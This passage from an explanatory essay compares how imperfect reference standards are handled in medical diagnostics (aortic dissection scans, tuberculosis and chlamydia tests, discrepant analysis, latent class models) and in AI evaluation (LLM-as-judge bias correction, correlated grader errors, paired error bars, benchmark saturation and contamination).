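Here that is 0.42 / 0.70, which gives the true rate of 60%.

The error was only two points because 60% is close to the accuracy of about 67% at which this grader's two kinds of mistake cancel out. Below that accuracy, a model's score is too high, and above it, the score is too low. A model that is right 20% of the time scores 34%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 83%. A real improvement of 10 points shows up as 7, and even a perfect model scores only 90%. An evaluator who didn't know this might think progress had slowed or the benchmark was saturated.

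Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the formula to language-model graders. They estimated the grader's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people had also graded. The margin of error must also include the uncertainty in those rates. In the example above, the raw score has a 95% margin of about 3 points either way, but the corrected score has a margin of about 8 points if the error rates are estimated from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers.

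In a test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models when GPT-4.1-mini was the grader. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Evaluators could also skip the automated grader and use the human labels directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. If a grader is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, it must be correct at least 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise, and more often if the true rate is far from 50%. None of the seven graders they examined on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

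### When the correction fails

The formula needs a grader that does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. If they add up to 1.1, it multiplies any error in the observed pass rate by ten. It can also give impossible pass rates. With the grader above, it would correct an observed rate of 15% to −7%, which would mean the sample was unlucky or the assumed error rates were wrong.

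A harder problem is that a grader's error rates may differ between models. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time, but the second writes more persuasive wrong answers, so the grader's specificity on its answers is 0.6 instead of 0.8. The second model's observed score is 70%. Correcting that score with the grader's error rates on the first model gives 71%, so the second model appears to lead by 11 points even though the two are equally accurate.

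*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a grader reversed the ranking of two models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw grades from Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points. Mistral Large had graded Gemma's answers only slightly better than chance. Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

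Another method, PPI++, starts from the human grades of each model's own answers and uses the automated grades only to refine them. It put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model. This is sensible, but each new model then needs its own human-graded sample, which removes much of the saving. In mathematics, where the grader's error rates for the two models were not clearly different, the shared correction still turned a near tie into a false 9-point gap.

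The correction also assumes that the human grades are correct. If the people who label the calibration set make mistakes, the grader's measured sensitivity and specificity are only apparent values, with the same problems as those measured for MRA against the aortogram. A grader that is better than its human labellers will look worse than it is, and the formula will then adjust for errors the grader did not make.

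### Graders that agree because they are wrong together

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators sometimes use one model's answers as the answer key, or treat agreement among several graders as proof that an answer is correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors.

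They then used the answers of some models as keys for grading the rest. Each key overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied it, because wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because right answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. The second result is the same problem as with the aortogram, and it makes an older model's answers a poor key for showing that a newer model has surpassed it.

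Adding graders helps less when they tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten graders. The usual formula for the effective number of independent graders is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation, so these ten counted as 3.5. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would, and together they counted as only 1.4 independent graders.

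The effective number describes how much evidence the votes contain, not how often the majority is right. The majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time. Adding weaker models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number to 3.8, but the expanded panel's majority was right only 91.5% of the time.

Even graders of different kinds may not be independent of each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper type of automated grader, and that the graders agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Shared training could explain this, but so could unstated conventions among the human raters, and the data could not show which explanation was right.

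### When the output is a ranking

Most benchmarks rank models instead of sorting cases into two groups, so their results don't fit into a four-cell table. Evaluators usually compare two benchmarks with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

A high correlation with the old benchmark may mean only that the new one is redundant. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro across a leaderboard of 4,576 models. Removing MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard's six benchmarks lost almost no information. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) treats pairs with correlations above 0.8 as substitutes, but adds that a redundant benchmark can still be useful to represent abilities that several benchmarks share. A new benchmark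 that ranks models the same way might also be worth adopting if it is cheaper or leaves more room for scores to rise.

A high correlation is weak evidence that two benchmarks agree on the models people most want to compare. If two benchmarks rank 50 models identically except that one reverses the top ten, their correlation is still 0.98, because it depends mostly on the large differences between weak and strong models. In *BenchScope*, the correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro fell to 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters.

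Two benchmarks may also agree because they share a flaw. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same design, such as multiple-choice questions, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same ability. *Benchmark^2* (2026) treats agreement with similar benchmarks as a mark of quality. This is a reasonable way to catch a badly built benchmark, but it would also penalise a successor that fixed a flaw the others shared.

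A low correlation between the old and new benchmarks can come from noise. A benchmark's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. Two benchmarks that measure exactly the same ability, with reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, will correlate at only about √(*r*₁*r*₂), which is 0.67 for reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. A saturated old benchmark could easily have a reliability of 0.5, because its ranking of the leading models depends largely on chance. A good new benchmark would then disagree with that ranking even if both tests measured the same ability.

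Evaluators can check for noise by comparing the old benchmark with itself. *BenchBrowser* (2026) repeatedly draws random samples from a benchmark, each the same size as the question set being tested, and measures how well their rankings match the full benchmark's. That gives a ceiling on the agreement anyone could expect from so few questions. The question sets it tested often fell far below the ceiling, with correlations sometimes near zero or negative, so sample size alone could not explain the disagreement. But ruling out noise does not show that the new benchmark is better. Desai and colleagues point out that two reasoning benchmarks may disagree because one or both are invalid, or because they define reasoning in different but legitimate ways.

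## How to choose between two tests when neither is known to be right

Researchers can find the better of two imperfect tests by checking the patients on whom the tests disagree against a third source of evidence. Glasziou and colleagues set out this method in 2008 and called the third source a "fair umpire". They argued that doctors can decide about a new test without a perfect reference standard, because they can judge the consequences of switching without knowing exactly how accurate either test is.

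Their paper gives three principles. The consequences of switching are easiest to examine in the patients on whom the tests disagree. Resolving those disagreements takes a fair umpire, which can make many mistakes as long as it does better than chance. Evidence such as what later happens to the patients, how they respond to treatment, or whether they had contact with the cause of the disease can serve as the umpire instead of another scan or blood test.

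### Counting only the disagreements

In the example of 1,000 patients with a suspected aortic dissection, MRA and the aortogram agreed on 803. The two tests share any mistakes they made on those patients, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the other 197.

| | Patients | With a dissection | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only on MRA | 116 | 81 (70%) | 35 |
| Positive only on the aortogram | 81 | 21 (26%) | 60 |

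Switching to MRA would therefore find 81 dissections that the aortogram misses but lose 21 that it finds, and it would replace 60 false alarms with 35. Doctors can't tell this from the two scans alone, but a third test can show whether disease is more common among patients positive only on MRA or those positive only on the aortogram. Suppose this umpire test has a sensitivity and a specificity of only 70%, far worse than either scan. It will be positive for 58% of the first group (0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30) and 40% of the second (0.26 × 0.70 + 0.74 × 0.30).

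The umpire's errors shrink the measured gap between the groups to Sn + Sp − 1 times its true size, where Sn and Sp are the umpire's sensitivity and specificity. Here that factor is 0.4, so a true gap of 44 percentage points appears as about 18. A fair umpire that does better than chance cannot reverse the order of the groups, and doctors can interpret the result without knowing its error rates, which the earlier correction formulas require.

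A weak umpire requires more patients. With groups of 116 and 81, the 18-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so it is barely large enough to rule out chance. An umpire that was right 60% of the time would shrink the gap to 9 points, and researchers would need about four times as many patients to show it as clearly. They would still save some work, because only patients on whom the two tests disagree need the umpire test. Bossuyt and colleagues also note that a study giving both tests to the same patients does not always have to verify every result.

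### Why prevalence drops out

The diagnostic odds ratio combines a test's sensitivity and specificity into one number:

Diagnostic odds ratio = Sn Sp / [(1 − Sn)(1 − Sp)]

It is the odds of a positive result among people with the condition, divided by the odds among people without it. In the earlier notation, with Sn₀ and Sp₀ for the old test and independent errors, the odds of disease in the two discordant groups are:

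Positive only on the new test: [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × Sn(1 − Sn₀) / [(1 − Sp)Sp₀]

Positive only on the old test: [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − Sn)Sn₀ / [Sp(1 − Sp₀)]

Dividing the top line by the bottom one cancels *p* and leaves the new test's diagnostic odds ratio divided by the old test's. Disease is therefore always more common in the group that is positive on the test with the higher diagnostic odds ratio. That ratio is about 219 for MRA and about 33 for the aortogram, so the odds of a dissection are 6.7 times as high in the MRA group. If only 10% of the patients had dissections, the share with a dissection would fall from 70% to 20% in the MRA group and from 26% to 4% in the aortogram group, but the odds would still differ by a factor of 6.7.

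The exact formula assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, but the ranking it gives often holds even when they aren't. If one test is both more sensitive and more specific, the patients positive only on that test must include more people with the disease, and fewer without it, than the patients positive only on the other test, however closely the tests' errors are related. If one test is more sensitive and the other more specific, related errors can change which group has the larger share of people with the disease.

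In that mixed case, the diagnostic odds ratio can also be higher for the less useful test, because it doesn't reflect how much a missed case matters compared with a false alarm. Suppose test A has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 70%, while test B has 90% and 95%. A has the higher diagnostic odds ratio, 231 against 171. But if 100 people in 1,000 are ill, switching from B to A finds 9 more cases and causes 225 more false alarms. Doctors need the number of patients in each group as well as the percentages.

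### When the umpire is biased

Suppose the umpire in the dissection example is another X-ray of flowing dye, so it tends to repeat the aortogram's errors. It detects 78% of the dissections the aortogram found but only 30% of those the aortogram missed. Among patients without a dissection, it is positive for 60% of those the aortogram wrongly flagged and 25% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity and specificity are still about 70%, the same as the fair umpire's.

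This umpire is positive for 28% of the patients who are positive only on MRA and 65% of those positive only on the aortogram. Doctors would wrongly conclude that they should keep the aortogram, and a larger study would only make them more confident. An umpire's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it is suitable for comparing two tests. Researchers have to ask why each test makes errors, and whether the umpire would make errors for the same reason.

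People who settle disagreements between two tests can be biased by seeing the tests' results. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* tested an AI program that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. Where the program disagreed with the radiologist's report, two readers reviewed the scan, and a third settled any difference between them. All three could see the report and the program's output. A reader who trusted colleagues more than software, or the reverse, would tend to side with the source they trusted more. Hiding both results at first would have removed that risk.

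A panel of doctors can work in this way. *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2007), a review of methods for Britain's health service, describes a study of heart failure in 405 patients with chronic lung disease. Two cardiologists, a lung specialist and a general practitioner made the diagnosis from all the available information except the new blood test under study. They split evenly on only 5 patients, and when they judged a random sample again without seeing their earlier decisions, the two sets of decisions nearly always matched (a kappa of 0.92). The panel was therefore reliable, but it could still lean towards whichever of the older tests its members were used to.

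### Exposure and later events as umpires

Contact with the cause of a disease can be a good basis for choosing between two tests, even though it is a poor diagnostic test itself. Latent tuberculosis, an infection without symptoms, has no gold standard test. The usual skin test can give a false positive in people who have had the BCG vaccine. Elispot, a newer blood test, detects immune cells that respond to particular proteins of the bacterium.

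Rutjes and colleagues describe how researchers compared the skin test with Elispot during a school outbreak. The researchers tested 535 people and used a school nurse's interviews to sort them into four groups by their contact with an infected person. Elispot results followed exposure more closely than skin test results did, whether the researchers measured exposure by closeness (*p* = 0.03) or by duration (*p* = 0.007). Vaccinated students were more likely to have a positive skin test (*p* = 0.002), but not a positive Elispot.

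Many people who sit near an infectious classmate escape infection, so exposure would be a bad way to diagnose any one student. But it was a fair way to compare the two tests, because the nurse's record did not depend on either of them. The vaccination result also helps explain the skin test's errors, as the clotted channels explained the aortogram's.

Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and evidence about what later happened to patients helped establish it as a test. Early studies scored the test against the existing definition of a heart attack, which combined electrocardiogram changes with older blood markers. Other researchers followed patients whose first electrocardiogram lacked one of the characteristic changes, and found that the higher a patient's troponin, the more likely a cardiac event was within 30 days. According to Rutjes and colleagues,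 studies like these led to the recommendation that doctors prefer troponin for diagnosing heart muscle injury. Someone choosing between two AI evaluations might similarly compare each one's scores with how the models later perform in use.

Follow-up can mislead because a disease can clear up, begin after the test, or never produce an event that anyone notices. Also, if doctors treat everyone who is positive on the old test, those patients may do well because of the treatment, and the old test's positive results will look like false alarms. The comparison is fair only if patients in both discordant groups receive similar care.

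### Trials of patients' outcomes

A randomised trial deals with the treatment problem directly. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012), in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, propose assigning patients at random to the old or the new test, using the same rules to treat everyone based on their result, and comparing the two groups' health afterwards. Unlike an accuracy study, a trial can show that a new test is better than the reference standard, and it works even where no reference standard exists.

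Such trials have to be large, because switching tests can change treatment only for patients on whom the tests disagree. If those patients make up a fifth of the total, the average benefit across the trial is a fifth of the benefit to them, and detecting it takes roughly 25 times as many randomised patients as a trial of those patients alone. *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2011) examines that smaller kind of trial, in which everyone has both tests and researchers randomise only those with conflicting results. Researchers would have to test five people to find each patient to randomise, so the number of people tested falls only about fivefold.

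Rodger and colleagues object that doctors would know the test results conflicted, which could affect which patients they enrol and how they treat them. They add that patients with conflicting results may differ from other patients, so the findings may not apply widely. The objection about enrolment is serious, but the second matters less for choosing between two tests, because patients with matching results would receive the same treatment either way.

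Trials also test the treatment along with the diagnosis. In one that Rutjes and colleagues discuss, researchers tried to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. They assigned 2,491 pregnant women either to usual care or to an ultrasound check of the arteries to the womb, followed by aspirin if the result was abnormal. Outcomes were no better in the ultrasound group. But only 239 women had an abnormal result and received aspirin, so the trial may have been too small. It's also possible that the scan picked the wrong women, or that the aspirin didn't help them.

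For some conditions, a trial would be unethical. Rodger and colleagues accept that researchers must be unsure which test is better before they randomise anyone. Aortic dissection is so deadly that few doctors would let chance decide whether to act on a positive MRA, so findings from surgery and autopsy are a better way to judge the tests.

### Repairing the old standard with a third test

Many researchers want figures for the new test's sensitivity and specificity, which comparing discordant groups doesn't provide, so they try to build a better reference standard from several imperfect tests. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, compared ways of doing this on 324 specimens from two clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test was an enzyme immunoassay for chlamydia, and the old standard was culture, which rarely gives a false positive but misses some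 infections. The third test was PCR, which copies the microbe's DNA until there is enough to detect. Rutjes and colleagues later added results from a statistical model.

| Standard for judging the immunoassay | Infected | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 7.1% | 87.0% | 97.7% |
| Culture, with PCR for the discordant cases | 8.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Positive on either culture or PCR | 9.0% | 82.8% | 99.0% |
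| Latent class model | 8.1% | 90.9% | 99.0% |

The immunoassay's sensitivity thus ranges from 83% to 92% on the same specimens, depending on the method.

Using PCR only where culture and the immunoassay disagreed is an example of discrepant analysis. It gives the highest sensitivity for the immunoassay because retesting can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody retests the agreements, so the new test's figures can rise but not fall. Tossing a coin for each of the 10 disagreements would give the immunoassay an expected sensitivity of about 94%, higher than the figure obtained with PCR.

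Even an excellent third test doesn't solve this problem. The imaginary dye-based test repeated all the aortogram's errors and added 25 of its own. A perfect third test would show that the aortogram was right about those 25 patients, but the dye-based test's figures would stay at 97% and 98%, well above its true 80% and 85%, because the aortogram shares its other mistakes and they go undetected.

Discrepant analysis resembles the method of Glasziou and colleagues, but researchers use it to estimate how accurate a test is rather than to choose the better of two. The 25 disagreements in this example are enough to show that the aortogram is the better test, but not how good either test is. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) therefore recommend also checking at least some of the cases where the tests agree. Alonzo and Pepe worked out how to weight such a sample. For instance, if researchers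 retest a tenth of the specimens that were negative on both tests, each infection they find counts as ten.

A composite reference standard avoids much of the bias by leaving the new test out of the definition of disease. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Dendukuri, Schiller and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a fixed, transparent rule for combining existing tests. In the chlamydia study, a specimen counted as infected if either culture or PCR was positive, whatever the immunoassay found. This meant running PCR on all 301 culture-negative specimens, including 294 that were also negative on the immunoassay, a group that discrepant analysis never examines. Two of those 294 were positive on PCR, which made the immunoassay's sensitivity 83%. It would have been 89% if none had been positive and 67% if nine had.

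Composites also have faults. If a composite counts a person as ill when any test is positive, false alarms accumulate as researchers add tests. If five tests each have a specificity of 98% and their errors are independent, the composite's specificity is only about 90%. Among 100 people of whom 8 are ill, it would wrongly label about 9 healthy people as ill. A composite that includes the incumbent also keeps the incumbent's false positives, so a successor that correctly clears those patients still looks wrong. Rutjes and colleagues warn that combining tests that detect different things can produce a definition that means little to doctors.

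Latent class analysis replaces the fixed rule with a statistical model. It assumes that each specimen belongs to one of two hidden groups, infected or uninfected, and that each test has its own sensitivity and specificity. It then finds the values that best fit the observed frequency of each pattern of results. Three tests give eight patterns, and since the counts must add up to the total, seven are free to vary. That is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns (the prevalence and two accuracy figures for each test). Two tests give only three free counts for five unknowns, which is why the earlier table for MRA and the aortogram fitted two contradictory sets of facts.

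The basic model assumes that the tests' errors are independent, which researchers cannot fully check with only three tests. If the errors are positively related, the model overstates accuracy, especially for the better tests. Researchers can add more tests or supply outside estimates through a Bayesian version of the model. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses the Bayesian version to estimate how much blood tests add to the skin test for latent tuberculosis. The model also defines its hidden groups mathematically, so its "infected" group may not match what doctors mean by infected.

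Of these methods, a composite that leaves out the new test is the easiest to defend when doctors already agree on the rule. Latent class estimates are a useful check if the tests work in very different ways. Rutjes and colleagues advise against discrepant analysis in general.

### When the new test finds a different condition

All of this assumes that both tests detect the same thing. That may not have been true in a trial Rodger and colleagues describe, which compared two ways to look for blood clots in the leg. Doctors either repeated an ultrasound scan or added a blood test, followed by an X-ray of the veins with dye (venography) if the blood test and ultrasound conflicted. The second strategy found 4% more clots, yet patients in the two groups did equally well, probably because the extra clots were mostly small ones in the calf that did not matter.

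Two fair umpires could then give opposite results. Examining the vein would confirm that the clots were real, but follow-up would suggest that finding them did not help the patients. Which umpire to use depends on what the test is for. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* similarly distinguishes clinical validity, which is how well a test identifies people with the condition, from clinical utility, which is whether using it improves their health.

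The reverse error is also possible. Rodger and colleagues imagine a device that ignores harmless clots but detects small ones that will grow. It would seem insensitive compared with venography, and researchers might abandon it even though patients would be better off with it.

Treating the extra cases can also do harm. In *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues ask when doctors may assume that a treatment proven in patients detected by the old test will also help those whom only the new test detects. The treatment has to reduce risk by a similar proportion in both groups, and the newly detected patients' untreated risk has to be high enough for the benefit to outweigh the treatment's harms. Suppose a drug halves the risk of a serious event but seriously harms 2% of the people who take it. If 10% of patients would have had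 an event without the drug, it prevents 5 events per 100 patients and seriously harms 2. If the newly detected cases are milder and only 2% would have had an event, the drug prevents 1 event per 100 patients and still seriously harms 2.

Better tests can change the definition of a disease. Rutjes and colleagues note that heart attacks now fall within a wider range of conditions, acute coronary syndrome, and that doctors can see ever smaller clots in the lungs. Who counts as having a disease can also depend on the reference standard. A pathologist may find inflammation in an appendix that would have recovered without surgery, so examining removed tissue identifies more cases of appendicitis than watching patients does.

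In such cases a single sensitivity figure can mislead. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* (2026) criticises current thinking on new tuberculosis tests for relying on sensitivity and specificity, which ignore the range of forms the disease takes. A new test that found ten more mild cases but missed five more severe ones would have a higher sensitivity, and many doctors would rightly refuse it. The case for the newer scans was clearer, because the haematomas that aortograms tend to miss were about as deadly as classic tears.

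### How much guidance exists

Formal advice on replacing a reference standard is scarce. In *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, a review published in August 2026, White, Langendam and colleagues screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that described how to establish a new standard. Seven were about methods, and six established a standard for a particular condition. Five of those six used a composite standard, which is not the approach that Glasziou and colleagues had proposed 18 years earlier.

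The review proposes a workflow with four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the reference standard, whether for patient care or for research.
2. Recognise when the current standard is imperfect.
3. Compare the candidates to replace it.
4. Decide whether adopting a new one will improve patient care.

Starting with the purpose makes sense because the calf clot example shows that researchers cannot choose an umpire without knowing it. The last step requires more than accuracy. White and colleagues still call for formal guidance, though statistics probably cannot supply all of it. Rutjes and colleagues describe validation as a gradual process in which scientists and doctors must decide for themselves when they have enough evidence to use a test with confidence.

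### How a successor can correct the standard it was checked against

People usually begin to trust a new test because it agrees with the old one. *Framework for the evaluation of new tests for tuberculosis infection* ranks such agreement as the lowest level of evidence. Still, some agreement seems necessary. Few doctors would have accepted a scan that contradicted the aortogram on the most obvious aortic dissections.

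If people trust a test because it matches the aortogram, they seem to have no grounds for trusting it over the aortogram when the two disagree. *Conceptual, Regulatory and Strategic Imperatives*, a paper on using brain-wave recordings to assess developmental disabilities, argues that one validation study cannot logically show that a new marker is better than a noisy or subjective reference test. The common hope that a new marker will be better may be justified if the marker has performed well across many disorders, treatments and settings.

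In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang finds a solution in the history of the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch. They trusted early instruments, in which air or liquid expanded along a tube with no numbered scale, because the level generally rose when things felt hotter. But if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the instrument gives a single reading. People came to trust the instrument over their hands, even though touch had given them their reason to trust it.

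Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People adopt a new standard that agrees with the old one in most cases, then use its greater precision and consistency to correct the old one in the rest. The two standards don't have to agree perfectly at first, and the old one doesn't have to be right about everything.

Later scientists faced a similar problem when they tried to find out which fluid expands evenly as it warms, because checking seemed to require a thermometer they already trusted. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers containing different amounts of air agreed closely. An object cannot have two temperatures at once, so the mercury thermometers could not all be right, and Regnault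 could prefer air thermometers without knowing any true temperature.

Epistemic iteration describes the rise of MRA fairly well. In the example, MRA and the aortogram agree on 803 patients in 1,000, enough to show that both scans respond to much the same thing. The reason to trust MRA on the 197 patients where they disagree comes from other evidence, such as what surgeons find.

The obvious objection to Chang's account is that a series of standards can grow more consistent without getting closer to the truth. Mathematicians who solve an equation by iteration can often check the answer by other means. Chang accepts that measurement may offer no such check, and judges progress by whether each new standard improves on qualities like precision and consistency. A standard could improve on all of these and still be wrong. The imaginary dye-based test agreed with the aortogram on 975 of 1,000 patients,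 but even if it gave the same results every time, it would still miss the clotted channels.

Thermometry was protected against this because temperature affects many things, including melting, boiling and the pressure of gases, and physicists later defined it without relying on any particular fluid. Diagnosis has the same protection only when the method used to settle disagreements works differently from both tests. Even then, researchers who check only the disagreements will miss the 4 dissections in the example that neither scan detected.

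## How an AI benchmark stops measuring what it was built to measure

AI benchmarks get worse over time through saturation and contamination, and flaws in their grading matter more as scores rise. The aortogram, by contrast, was no worse at finding dissections after MRA arrived than before. Doctors without an MRA scanner could go on using it, and they knew roughly what it missed.

A benchmark can stop measuring what it was built to measure before anyone has a replacement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, one of its frontier models, omits results on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images, which the company would normally have reported. Anthropic had found a large fraction of the images in the model's training data and had no good way to estimate how much they raised the score.

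### How large a lead has to be

Some differences between scores are due only to chance. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of whether models can fix real software bugs, has 500 tasks, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If the errors in two models' scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, about 2.5 points, and a lead would need to be about 5 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6%, a gap of one task.

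Five points is too strict when both models attempt the same tasks. A task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so an unlucky choice of tasks lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends comparing models task by task. As with the patients on whom two scans disagree, only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails affect the result. If *b* is the share of the *n* tasks that only the first model solves and *c* the share that only the second solves, the first model's lead is *b* − *c*, and:

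Standard error of the lead = √([*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / *n*)

Suppose one model leads another by 2 points on a 500-task benchmark, or 10 tasks. If their results differ on 50 tasks, with the first model solving 30 and the second solving the other 20, the standard error of the lead is 1.4 points. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. If their results differ on only 20 tasks, split 15 to 5, the standard error is 0.9 points and the chance falls to about 4%. Both cases can produce the same two scores, so a reader who sees only the scores can't tell whether chance could easily explain the lead.

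With 50 differing tasks, the paired comparison is as precise as an unpaired one with three times as many tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Wang (2025), who also found paired analysis several times more powerful. To compare more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated-measures analysis of variance, which gives the same answer as the paired test for two models.

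Small leads are also less trustworthy because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models, using two scaffolds (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands). A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points could be noise. Averaging five runs, as Anthropic does, would cut a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points to about 0.7, but it would not remove the error that comes from having only 500 tasks.

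The 500 tasks also come from just 12 open-source projects, and a model that knows one project well tends to do well on all its tasks. If each project supplied about 42 tasks and results within a project had a correlation of only 0.05, the standard error for performance on projects of this kind would rise from 1.8 points to about 3.1. *evalci* (2026) introduces software for these calculations and notes that allowing for related results can more than triple the standard error. According to Messing (2026), also cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

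None of these formulas covers a change of set-up. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, depending on the scaffold. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits. It re-ran key models and left the older results off its default chart because the old and new scores were not comparable.

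### Saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if the leading models' scores are too close together to distinguish statistically and are approaching the highest that models can reach on it. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated, since a better model may still pull ahead. Their definition leaves out human performance, because models can still differ clearly after they overtake people.

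To test for saturation, they compare the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, with its standard error:

Saturation index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error of the gap

The index is near 1 when the top five models are practically tied and near 0 when the gap between them is much larger than its error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points, and the index was 0.22.

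Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks. Twenty-nine had an index of 0.7 or higher, their threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or higher.

That share depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues count tasks. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, they use the square root of the number of tasks in the formula for the standard error, so MATH-500 counts as having about 22 problems. With all 500, its index would be about 0.14, which they would class as low saturation, even though its first and fifth models would be only 1.4 standard errors apart, too close for most statisticians to call a clear difference. When they tried the full number of tasks, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore more useful for ranking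 benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also tests only the first of the two conditions. LiveBench, whose makers update its questions regularly, had an index of 0.99 even though the leading models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be highly saturated (54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old), but the trend was not statistically significant. In a model that combined all the factors, age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects. Part of the effect of the number of items comes from the definition of the saturation index, which divides by a standard error that shrinks as items are added.

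Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as one that had lasted well. At best, though, expert writing seems to delay saturation. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 90.4% on the harder second version, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

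Hiding the test data made no measurable difference to saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. There is also little reason to expect hidden answers to prevent saturation, because a model can still get better at the subject without memorising the test. So the finding isn't an argument against hiding answers to prevent contamination.

Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice did not help either. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average.

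Saturation can be good news. If the leading models all score near 100% on a valid benchmark, they can do the task, and developers can move on to a harder one. High scores are weaker evidence of ability on MATH-500, which Akhtar and colleagues list as contaminated.

### Contamination

A developer can check for contamination by searching its own training data. Anthropic did this for CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and found most of its questions and answers in the data.

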